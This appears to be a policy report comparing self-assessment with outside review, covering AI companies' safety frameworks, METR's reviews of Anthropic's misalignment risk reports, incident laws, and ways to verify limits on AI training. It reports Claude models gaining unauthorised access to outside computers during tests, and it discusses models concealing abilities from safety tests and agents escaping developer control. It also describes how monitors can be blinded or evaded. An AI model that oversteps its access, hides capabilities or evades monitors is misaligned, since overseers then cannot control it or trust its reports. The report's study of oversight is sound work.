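Using outside auditors made little difference by itself. Gujarat's factories had employed them for 13 years before the experiment, and most of what they wrote was useless to the regulator. Reports became more accurate when factories could no longer choose or pay their auditors and someone else repeated a sample of the measurements. The plants that had the most to fear from an accurate report then changed their conduct.

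In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Andrew King similarly argues that effective industry schemes are backed by pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation. They also evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and give members a forum for revising the rules. The nuclear power industry's own safety institute, which King and Lenox contrast with Responsible Care, fits this description. It could pass its assessment of a plant to the federal regulator, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

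The studies also differ on who improved. In Gujarat the dirtiest plants changed most, while among the American companies that promised to police themselves, those with the worst records changed least. Different countries and methods could explain some of this. It may also be that voluntary promises mainly help organisations that already want to behave well, while accurate outside measurement with a credible penalty influences the rest.

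### From factories to governments

These findings apply fairly directly to companies that develop AI. Such companies are subject to national governments, and if they choose and pay their own assessors, they have the same conflict of interest as Gujarat's factories. The findings apply much less to states. Gujarat's regulator could cut off a factory's electricity, but no international body has comparable leverage over a major military power. American chemical companies that stayed out of Responsible Care still had to obey pollution law, whereas a state that ignores a voluntary scheme for military AI may face no other check. Armed forces also have more reason than factories to hide their weaknesses.

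Governments could still copy the way Gujarat's experiment chose and paid its auditors. Without any power to punish, a group of states could let an international organisation select reviewers, pay them from a common budget and have a second team repeat some of their work. This would probably improve the reports more than the conduct they describe, because most of the Gujarat plants that faced only mild penalties did not clean up. Other states might add some pressure by refusing to buy military AI from suppliers that reject review, as they do with security companies, but this would have little effect on a country that builds its own.

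The Gujarat results apply best within a single government, where someone has authority over the people being assessed. If a military programme office hires the contractor that tests its AI system, the contractor has the same reason to please its client as Gujarat's auditors had. A defence minister could assign the testers centrally, pay them from a separate budget and order unannounced retests of one system in five.

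## What AI companies report about themselves, and what reviewers found

AI companies test their own models before releasing them and usually decide for themselves whether the results are good enough. Factories in Gujarat, by comparison, had to hire someone else to take their pollution readings. But since 2023 AI companies have published much more about their testing than armed forces have about theirs, and outsiders have begun to grade the companies' work.

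### From a new model to a published result

Suppose a company has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, and wants to know whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

A company first decides which dangers to look for. Boulanin and colleagues found that the major developers all treat misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or influence operations as a priority. Each company's managers and safety staff draw up its list of dangers, so the list will omit any that none of them has thought of.

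The company then sets a threshold, the level of ability at which it promises to add safeguards or stop, such as "significant help to a person with basic training in biology". The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has pointed out that words like "significant" are hard to define. If volunteers get 25% of the steps right with an ordinary search engine and 40% with the model, a company that set no figure in advance can decide afterwards whether a 15-point gain is significant.

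Most companies test for such abilities in two ways. The first is a benchmark, for which specialists write a large set of questions with known answers, from undergraduate material to facts that few people outside the field know. Another AI program can mark the answers, so the test is easy to repeat and its results are easy to compare between models. But a benchmark does not show how deep a model's knowledge goes. Companies usually write the questions themselves or with independent researchers, but they need a government's help if the questions draw on classified knowledge.

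In red-teaming, people try to make the model do something dangerous and to get around its safeguards. Microsoft has used its own staff for this, while OpenAI and Anthropic have also brought in outside specialists. The results depend heavily on who does the testing. OpenAI found that the experts who tested GPT-4 varied in creativity, motivation and skill. With two earlier models, its testers concentrated on malware and misleading political content, and did not foresee that people would use the models to write spam for a dubious medical product or act out racist fantasies. Independent researchers could look for unforeseen uses after release, but companies' terms of use often discourage or prevent this.

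The company's leaders then decide whether to release the model, add safeguards or hold it back. They can filter dangerous answers, check users' identities or monitor how people use the model. Filters also block harmless requests and can slow the model down, so the same leaders have to weigh safety against the appeal of a product they need to sell.

Finally, the company decides what to publish, and it usually publishes a general description without technical detail. In a closed meeting with SIPRI's researchers, several company representatives said that too much detail would help malicious users get around the safeguards. They preferred to share the details with other companies and with government institutes. The concern is reasonable, but a company that had run poor tests could give the same explanation.

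### What the safety frameworks promise

A safety framework is a company's public account of how it will carry out these steps. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, leading developers committed to publishing one. Twelve had done so by the time Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded the frameworks for SaferAI, a nonprofit, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored each company on 65 weighted criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

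Their ideal framework starts with the largest risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. The company then links a measurable sign of danger to a measurable standard of protection. It might promise that if volunteers using the model complete 40% of the steps towards a weapon, its filters will stop 99% of requests for such help, and that it will pause if the filters fall short. An outsider who knew both figures could tell whether the company had kept its promise.

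Of the twelve companies, Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%. The median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it adopted, for each criterion, the best practice that any of the twelve had promised.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score with every best practice |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating them | 17% | 39% |
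| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without defining them, and most scored close to zero on looking for dangers not already on their lists. Companies tended to write that they "may consider" major decisions such as pausing development. Several measured their risk against their competitors', so the industry could lower its standards together without any company breaking its commitments. Seven scored zero for involving internal auditors, and only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to that of a senior risk officer.

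The low marks partly reflect a demanding standard, because nuclear operators have had decades to develop their methods. The 54% figure is harder to excuse, because each practice that counts towards it has already been promised by at least one competitor, although adopting them all together could be expensive.

Some companies had also weakened their commitments over time without clear reasons. Stelling and colleagues suggest that the frameworks may be more useful for improving a company's own risk management than for holding it to account. This matches the distinction between using self-assessment to learn and using it to reassure others. A sentence like "we may consider pausing" can start a useful argument inside a company, but it contains no specific commitment that a foreign government could check.

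### Whether companies kept their promises to the White House

In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company uses outside red-teamers. They searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and gave a point only if they found evidence there that the company had done what it promised.

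The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

Companies scored lowest on protecting their model weights, the files that make up a trained model. A foreign intelligence service that stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, so the other five must have averaged a little over half.

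The 11 companies that scored zero may still have protected their models. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies have good reason not to describe their defences against spies, and that these companies had not promised to do so. They also note that the commitment hardly suited some of the signatories, because they mostly don't develop models. Meta, another of the 11, was giving away the weights of its leading models at the time.

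Grading published text can also favour the wrong company. A company with three testers and a good writer who produces 40 pages about their work will probably score higher than one that has 30 testers but publishes only two pages. Once the criteria are public, the first company can raise its score further by adding text to meet them, which costs far less than hiring testers. The six top scorers on the White House commitments were all members of the Frontier Model Forum. They may well be the most careful companies, but they are also large and can afford to document what they do.

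Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show that a company had met them, and that companies report their progress, for instance after six months. This would make it harder for companies to score well by making general statements, though someone would still have to check the evidence.

### A form for developers and a handbook for engineers

Companies report to the G7's Hiroshima AI Process through a common OECD questionnaire, so readers do not have to search through hundreds of documents. The first 24 reports are public. OECD staff analysed the first 20 in 2025 and found that large technology firms generally had more established practices, especially for assessing risks to society as a whole. Few other companies used watermarks or similar ways to label content made by AI.

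The OECD's May 2026 revision added no check on the substance of the answers, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Unmitigated?*, describe the reporting as voluntary, self-attested and unverified. The G7 code behind the questions is also very general. Boulanin and colleagues point out that it gives little guidance on which risks to prioritise or how to test for them, so two companies can answer the same question by describing quite different kinds of work.

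Saeri and colleagues examined what large companies in every industry disclose about AI. They collected 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 of the next 900, and recorded which of 24 AI risks each company acknowledged. An AI model did much of the searching and classifying, and people reviewed its work. Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risk. They estimate that 62% of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none.

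The five risks that companies acknowledged most often included weapons and cyberattacks, counted as one risk in the study. Almost no companies mentioned the risk that developers and states will race to build AI at the expense of safety, although a panel of 272 experts had rated it among the most severe. A company winning such a race has little reason to mention it. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

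The sample leaves out companies that were not listed on a stock exchange in December 2025, including OpenAI and Anthropic, which write about misalignment at length. Even a single sentence in an annual report is also enough to count as acknowledging a risk.

UNODA's handbook, by Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink, explains to individual engineers and researchers how decisions about developing and releasing research affect the risk of misuse. They have no form to submit and nobody to report to, so they can use the handbook only for learning.

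The SIPRI report gives the example of a robotics researcher deciding how to release a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. Posting it online would make it available to every army and armed group. The researcher could leave out the most sensitive details, release a version with fewer functions or consult the university's review board. But these boards usually act only when asked, and researchers, especially junior ones, often don't ask.

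### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Some companies have also let outsiders examine evidence that the public cannot see. The longest series of published reviews is about Anthropic and comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic concluded that the risk from misalignment was low. It argued that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they conceal, that it is unlikely to have missed severe misalignment, and that its monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe if such misalignment were present. Anthropic had called the risk very low in its previous report, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's summary of the 186-page August report.

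Anthropic also changed an earlier rating for chemical and biological weapons to a worse one, because it had found an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous material. The company had not noticed the gap when it wrote its previous report. Its earlier self-assessment was therefore an honest mistake, which readers could not have detected from the published version alone.

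On 20 October 2026 METR published its assessment of the misalignment argument, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the internal version of the risk report and call their review relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk in July had been low.

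The reviewers' main reason, however, was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to its efforts to train the models to behave well. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their main reason becomes weaker with each more capable model, which matters for the next assessment.

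Jurkovic and colleagues also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Withholding these examples made Anthropic look better, whereas secrecy may have made companies in the White House study look worse than they were.

METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) judged that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. In November, METR reviewed the August report's section on the same subject and agreed that the risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

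Anthropic changed its threshold for automated AI research between the February and August reports. It disclosed the change, whereas Stelling and colleagues had found companies failing to disclose such changes. Readers comparing the two reports still have to work out how much of any difference comes from the models and how much from the new threshold.

The company and its reviewer also influence each other's texts. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR read drafts of Anthropic's first pilot report, and both sides revised their documents before publication. Exchanging drafts can remove mistakes early, but it also makes it harder for readers to see what the company would have published without a reviewer.

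### Assessors inside the companies

For the October review, Anthropic had the right to veto publication or remove any passage. It did neither, and METR made only minor changes after seeing the company's comments. But readers had to consider that Anthropic might have blocked a harsher review.

Anthropic announced different terms on 15 October 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*. It had begun to give a METR team access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the six METR staff have company equipment and desks and can use internal tools. Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings, but it can no longer veto their reports. So the headline of Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) describes them as evaluators the company cannot silence. Anthropic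 also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Its evaluators other than METR have less access and more limited rights to publish.

The first major product of METR's closer access, a study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research, appeared on 5 November. METR's staff spent eleven weeks on the study, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 times or as high as 3 times.

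Readers can't check much of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The report opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk freely, and its agreement allowed it to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

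Anthropic removed nothing from the earlier review, which it could have vetoed, but removed a great deal from the later assessment, most likely because METR had seen much more by then and so had more to reveal. Closer access gives the assessor a better basis for its judgement but can leave the public relying more on the assessor's word. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. Another team cannot repeat an analysis if the main evidence is missing.

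OpenAI described a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, each working within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. If OpenAI releases the model before the assessment is published, the delay can matter as much as a redaction.

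METR had already tried a broader approach for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would operate outside their developers' control. Assessing several companies in the same period makes it easier to see whether one of them is unusual.

Outside assessors can also improve a company's self-assessment before they reach any conclusion. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' computers during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a set-up error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found the incidents by using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that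 the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

Anthropic's staff, not METR, found the fourth incident, because they had to prepare their records for somebody else. The episode also shows how an honest company can miss something in its own files even when it is searching for it.

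All of these arrangements are external evaluation, because the company invites its assessors. METR took no payment from Anthropic apart from free use of its AI models, which avoids one of the problems Gujarat's auditors had. But no law prevented Anthropic from choosing a different assessor or none. In October the company referred to a White House accord whose signatories had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators, but that pledge is also voluntary.

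### Small companies, and the large companies' case

Very few developers could host a team like METR's. SIPRI's researchers found a wide gap between the large American companies, which can employ biologists and chemists to test their models, and smaller firms, which make up most of Europe's AI industry. The smaller firms typically had little or no money or staff for detecting misuse. They wanted checklists, self-assessments and simple ways to screen customers that they could use without a compliance department. Self-assessment would improve on what these firms do now, but it gives the largest companies a way to limit outsiders' access.

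Competition can lead even the large companies to abandon good intentions, which is part of the reason Boulanin and colleagues do not think self-governance will be enough. A company that spends an extra three months on testing bears the disadvantage of the delay alone, while everyone shares the benefit. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google and Anthropic reportedly hurried to release their own products. Many people who worked on safety at OpenAI later left because they thought the company was not careful enough. In 2025 Meta and YouTube relaxed some of their restrictions as the political mood in the United States changed.

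The large companies reply that they are best placed to develop safety methods, because they have the technical expertise. They fear that heavy regulation would slow innovation and help competitors in countries with looser rules. Voluntary commitments are also easier to change as the technology develops. European regulators accepted part of this argument when they decided not to require particular risk-prevention measures, reportedly because the methods were too immature.

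Companies have better access than outside assessors to the unreleased models, training records and internal logs that the tests require. This access matters, as METR changed its opinion of Anthropic's monitoring when it saw material that the public had not. But companies decide who gets access, so outsiders' lack of it is a better reason to admit them than to let companies assess themselves. Companies' claim to greater expertise is weaker for weapons. Governments hold the classified knowledge about nuclear weapons, so companies have asked them to help write the tests.

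### Laws that turn promises into duties

Since 2025 several governments have made parts of this voluntary system compulsory for the largest developers.

| Law | Starts | Main duties | Enforcement or outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
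| New York, RAISE Act | January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois, SB 315 | January 2027 | Duties similar to New York's and California's | Annual independent audits from 2028 |
| European Union, AI Act | In stages since August 2024 | Assess and reduce the systemic risks of the most capable general-purpose models | Companies that sign a code of practice give their frameworks to the EU's AI Office |

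The details on New York come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), and the details on Illinois come from Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

California requires companies to write a framework and can fine them for breaking it, but does not set how much risk is acceptable. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. The threat of fines gives companies' lawyers a reason to keep the text vague. A court could recognise a breach if a company promised to pause at a stated test score and didn't, but probably not if the company had written only that it "may consider" pausing. The EU's code of practice partly avoids this problem by specifying what a framework has to contain. Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act duties it helps companies meet are mandatory.

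Reporting duties depend on how the law defines an incident. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, compare the definitions. California's covers four kinds of event:

- theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model that deceives its developer, outside a test designed to provoke deception, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely

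New York has adopted the same definition. A model breaking into another company's computers, as Claude did, counts only if one of the listed events also happens. The EU requires companies to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, but its definition of a serious incident does not cover near misses. Aviation and other dangerous industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but AI has no widely used equivalent, so regulators will learn little from them.

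The company also has to notice the incident and decide that it fits the definition. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents. A 15-day deadline is of little use if the company finds the evidence seven months later, as Anthropic did with the January 2026 incident.

Illinois goes furthest towards an outside check, but its audits do not begin until 2028, and their value will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors. Some evidence from another field suggests that compulsory disclosure can change conduct even without detailed rules. Saeri and colleagues cite a study of Britain's requirement that listed companies report their greenhouse gas emissions, which found that those companies then cut emissions by about 8% compared with similar companies elsewhere in Europe. However, emissions are measured in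 a common unit, and nobody has yet agreed on one for the risk that a model helps somebody build a weapon.

### Companies that sell to armed forces

These laws leave out much of the industry that matters most to other states' armies. The EU's act does not cover AI systems made exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The American state laws apply to large developers of frontier models, so they miss most of the firms that build drones or targeting software. The distinction between civilian and military companies is also becoming less clear. Boulanin and colleagues observe that OpenAI, Google and Meta are no longer reluctant to take military contracts.

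Defence ministries that use one of the toolkits for buyers may question suppliers of military AI, but those suppliers have no common standard for their own conduct. UNIDIR and the UN human rights office are trying to provide one. UNIDIR's *Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain* describes a planned set of voluntary principles and practical guidelines, covering choices about design, data, testing and maintenance after delivery. A shared set could especially help small defence ministries, which could ask every bidder the same questions without having to write their own.

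The contributors so far include Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation, along with some others that chose not to be named. Companies can help write the framework without endorsing it or committing to follow it. UNIDIR may need to offer those terms for arms suppliers to take part, but a company could advertise its role in drafting the principles while ignoring them in its own work.

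## Whether binding limits on AI could be verified

Inspectors could probably learn to check some limits on AI within a few years, but for others they may never have much more than the state's word. People who defend self-assessment often argue that there is no alternative, because nobody can verify what another country does with software. If that were true, the weaknesses of self-reports would hardly matter, but research since at least 2023 has found the claim too sweeping. This research consists mostly of feasibility studies and expert interviews, with a few laboratory tests in 2026.

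### Data centres, models and weapons

A treaty could limit the large-scale training and use of AI in data centres. It could require particular models to have certain properties, such as refusing to help design a pathogen. Or it could restrict what AI does inside a weapon or a command system. A brief by the UN's Scientific Advisory Board, summarised in CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, defines AI verification as independent confirmation of how a system was trained, what it can do and whether its safety testing was sound. That definition covers data centres and models but not weapons.

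Data centres are the easiest of these to check because they are large and full of specialised equipment. Training a frontier model takes thousands of AI chips running for months, and very few companies can make such chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. A site with computing power equal to 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts continuously. It fits into a building of roughly 2,000 square metres, but its large cooling towers are conspicuous because only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower.

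Inspectors can tell from chips, power and buildings that computing is going on, but not what it is for. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors in a data centre would find no physical trace distinguishing permitted from prohibited computation. They would have to monitor the chips in use, or keep records good enough to reconstruct the work later.

A model's properties are harder to check. Inspectors must be sure that they are testing the model the state uses, the state must be sure that the inspectors will not steal it, and the test must measure the right thing. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider the first two problems nearly solved in theory, at least for basic tests, although current chips may not withstand an attack by a capable state. The third is further from being solved.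 *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) finds no test, equivalent to arms inspectors' physical measurements, that would detect harm from an AI system before it happens.

AI inside a weapon leaves the fewest traces. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) considers several ways for a state to show that a weapon obeys a limit. The state could open the weapon to prove that the AI has no control over firing, but inspectors would learn a great deal else about the design, and a remote computer could still send the order to fire. It could also prove that the onboard computer is too weak for full autonomy, or that the weapon contains an approved model, though its engineers could replace that model as soon as the inspectors left. In command systems, inspectors could confirm that an officer has to press a button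 before a strike, but not whether the officer thinks about the decision first.

Harack and colleagues concluded that nobody could verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing in 2025, but that five years of serious effort would probably make it possible. They rated the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" in 2025 and only "limited" after the same effort.

### Six layers of evidence

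Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, set out a detailed verification plan for data centres. They reviewed the literature and asked 18 specialists in interviews to find errors in their analysis or answer technical questions. Under the plan, organisations that own or use thousands of AI chips first declare how many they have and what they do with them. Verifiers then have to establish that the declared work took place as described and obeyed the rules, that the declared chips did nothing else, and that no other large groups of chips exist. Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate kinds of evidence, which they call layers.

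AI chips could keep signed records of the programs they run and the data they use. These would be the most exact evidence available, unless a state broke the chips' security and forged the records. One hardware specialist told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every security module they had obtained. States may also distrust chips that a rival designed. Manufacturers cannot repair most hardware flaws after production, and replacing four million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

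Network taps would copy a sample of the data passing between chips so that analysts could compare it with the declared work. Large-scale training uses thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, while a finished model can run on dozens or a few hundred. A state could evade the taps by encrypting its traffic or sending it over an untapped link. The fastest links are also inside proprietary hardware, which manufacturers would have to redesign to add taps, and taps placed further away capture less. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording traffic at the connection between a data centre and the outside world. This design does not address how to find undeclared chips.

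Electrical sensors could show whether a data centre uses more power than its declared work requires. Verifiers would also repeat randomly chosen parts of that work on computers that both sides had secured, to check that the results match. A state might evade these checks by inventing a record that passes the repeat test, slowing a secret training run until it resembles ordinary use, or keeping the run small enough to fall within the measurement error.

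The remaining layers depend on people. Whistleblower programmes would give employees regular private meetings with verifiers and perhaps financial rewards. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to its early Gemini models, so a comparable secret project would have many potential witnesses. A state could respond by using a small, loyal team and watching it closely, which becomes easier as AI takes over more of the engineering.

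Verifiers could also interview employees who do not want to expose anything and compare their answers, though some will be able to lie convincingly. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing better lie detectors, because governments could abuse them.

Intelligence agencies can use informants, intercepted messages and hacking without the other state's consent. But good counter-intelligence may defeat these methods, other countries have difficulty checking the agencies' reports, and the agencies can be badly wrong, as they were about Iraq in 2003.

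Verifiers gain from combining layers because evading one can expose a state to another. A government that wants to sabotage the chips' own records needs engineers to find or build in a flaw, and any of them might talk. But a violator will also look for the task that verifiers do worst. If they detect 95% of secret training at declared sites but only 30% of hidden sites, a sensible violator builds a hidden site and faces a 30% risk. Three independent layers that each detect 30% of hidden sites would together detect

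1 − 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 66%

If the three layers always fail together, the figure stays at 30%. Some of the six could easily fail together. A police state that frightens its engineers into silence weakens both whistleblowing and interviews, and probably makes it harder for foreign agencies to recruit informants.

### Tests of the electrical method

Most of the 2026 research consists of designs and surveys, but there have been some laboratory tests of monitoring chips by their electricity use. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes two earlier experiments in which software learned to recognise training with 97% and 98% accuracy, one from a chip's electrical current and the other from its internal readings. When operators disguised the training in ways the software had not seen, detection fell as low as 48% in the experiment on current, but an extra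 check raised it to at least 98%. In the other experiment, detection fell to 43%.

Kimpson tried Scher and Thiergart's suggestion to record a chip's current during permitted work and later flag anything that looks different. The verifier then does not have to guess how a cheat might disguise training. A probe on one chip's power supply collected 23.4 hours of data. The method caught all 188 episodes of training hidden between periods of declared use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

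The monitor's weak point was the reference recordings used to set its alarm level. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the monitor completely missed one of the hidden training runs and gave the verifier no warning that anything was wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recording closely, so the sensor reduces the need for access but does not remove it.

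The experiment used a very small model on a single chip, and Kimpson did not test the detector against an operator who adjusted the disguise to beat it. The results therefore do not show how well the method would work on 10,000 chips owned by a state willing to spend billions on evasion.

Mathematical proofs that a computation ran as claimed could eventually replace some of these measurements, but so far they are expensive. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) breaks down the costs for running a model, light fine-tuning and small-scale training, all of which are much smaller jobs than training a frontier model.

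### Inspectors in place of missing technology

Scher and Thiergart rely more on inspectors than Baker and colleagues do. In their low-technology scheme, states report where their AI data centres are and how many chips each contains, and keep these reports up to date. Inspectors count a random sample of the chips and install cameras to make sure that none are removed. Operators also record what the chips do in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. Inspectors need these self-reports as claims to check, but do not assume that they are true.

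Scher and Thiergart mainly argue that access can often make up for missing technology. A verifier who lacks a reliable sensor can still identify a training run by reading the code, if the state allows it. Baker and colleagues treat cameras, satellite images and inspections for hidden sites only as supplements, because a determined state could get round them. They differ partly because Scher and Thiergart assume that governments have already decided to cooperate and will accept a good deal of intrusion.

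Under one of Scher and Thiergart's proposals, inspectors would check cables and need no access to code. Technicians would connect chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and slow ones outside it. A group could still answer users' questions in text but would be of little use in a large training run. They think this could be ready in less than a year. However, the slow links could hamper models that handle images and video, and better methods of training over slow connections might make the limits ineffective.

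Both studies propose tracking chips from the factory rather than mainly searching for suspicious buildings. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the field is small. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report by Harack and colleagues, as did Miles Brundage, who worked on the six-layer study. Koopmanschap and Barten took much of their account of a sufficient monitoring system from another paper by Scher. The judgements in these papers are informed, but few rest on experiments.

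### One declaration and four lies

Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of more than 10 million chip-hours without approval. A state declares two data centres, with 20,000 and 10,000 chips. It reports that over 30 days they ran existing models and trained one approved model on a listed set of data. The chips could have supplied

30,000 chips × 720 hours = 21.6 million chip-hours

The state has also begun a forbidden run that needs 10.8 million chip-hours, or 5,000 chips for 90 days. It could hide the run in three ways:

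- **Hidden site:** it leaves out a third data centre with 5,000 chips.
- **False label:** the smaller declared centre spends half its time on the forbidden run and reports this as ordinary use.
- **Skimming:** 5% of the declared chips work on the forbidden run all the time.

A fourth lie is about the approved model. The state trained it partly on dangerous biological data and left that data off the list. The table shows what each layer would probably catch if it worked as intended.

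| Layer | Hidden site | False label | Skimming | Unlisted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records kept by chips | Only if chips stop working without a licence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Network taps | No | Yes | Only with very complete coverage | Perhaps |
| Sensors and repeated work | No | Yes, with a sound reference recording | No, if 5% is within the error | Only if a repeated part used the data |
| Whistleblowers | If builders or suppliers talk | If engineers talk | Unlikely, as few people need to know | If data staff talk |
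| Interviews | If answers conflict | If answers conflict | Unlikely | If answers conflict |
| Intelligence | Perhaps | Perhaps | Unlikely | Unlikely |

Taps and sensors miss the hidden site because nobody has installed any there. Baker and colleagues propose filling this gap by checking the location and ownership of random samples of chips, from manufacture to destruction, or by locking servers so that they cannot do forbidden work. Tracking works well for new chips but less well for those already sold. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that researchers had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but had matched only 15% of them to a building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, but that around a million chips would still be unaccounted for, far more than the 5,000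 needed for the hidden site in the example.

Satellites might also miss some data centres. In the analysis that Koopmanschap and Barten rely on, a program that classified satellite images recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in the sample but missed all four smaller ones. A site with 5,000 chips draws about 5 megawatts. A data centre with 100 chips fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive cooling equipment outside. Koopmanschap and Barten think that even 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape notice if a state actively conceals the site.

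Skimming a small share of chip time is slower but hard to detect. If verifiers can account for chip use only to within 5%, the state can divert 1.08 million chip-hours a month and finish the forbidden run in ten months. Verifiers could add up the monthly gaps, as nuclear inspectors do with missing material. That would help if their errors were random, but not if their method always erred in the same direction.

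A true declaration could also pass all six layers while a danger goes undetected. If the approved model conceals an ability during its safety tests, the state may not know about it either.

### Objections and replies

Secrecy is probably the hardest obstacle, because the evidence that proves compliance may also help a rival. Model weights and training code are among the most valuable things an AI developer owns. Confidential Computing, a feature of some AI chips, offers a partial solution by letting two parties run an agreed program on secret data and see only the result. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. Harack and colleagues go further, proposing a neutral data centre that both sides guard, where a test could return only "pass" or "fail". This may be acceptable for a company's model, but a defence ministry would have to trust the arrangement with information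 that could lose it a war if it leaked.

The cost of verification depends on the method. Monitoring every chip could require millions of sensors, while using one sensor per server rack would be cheaper but less precise. Replacing insecure chips is so expensive that states would probably do it only as the chips wore out.

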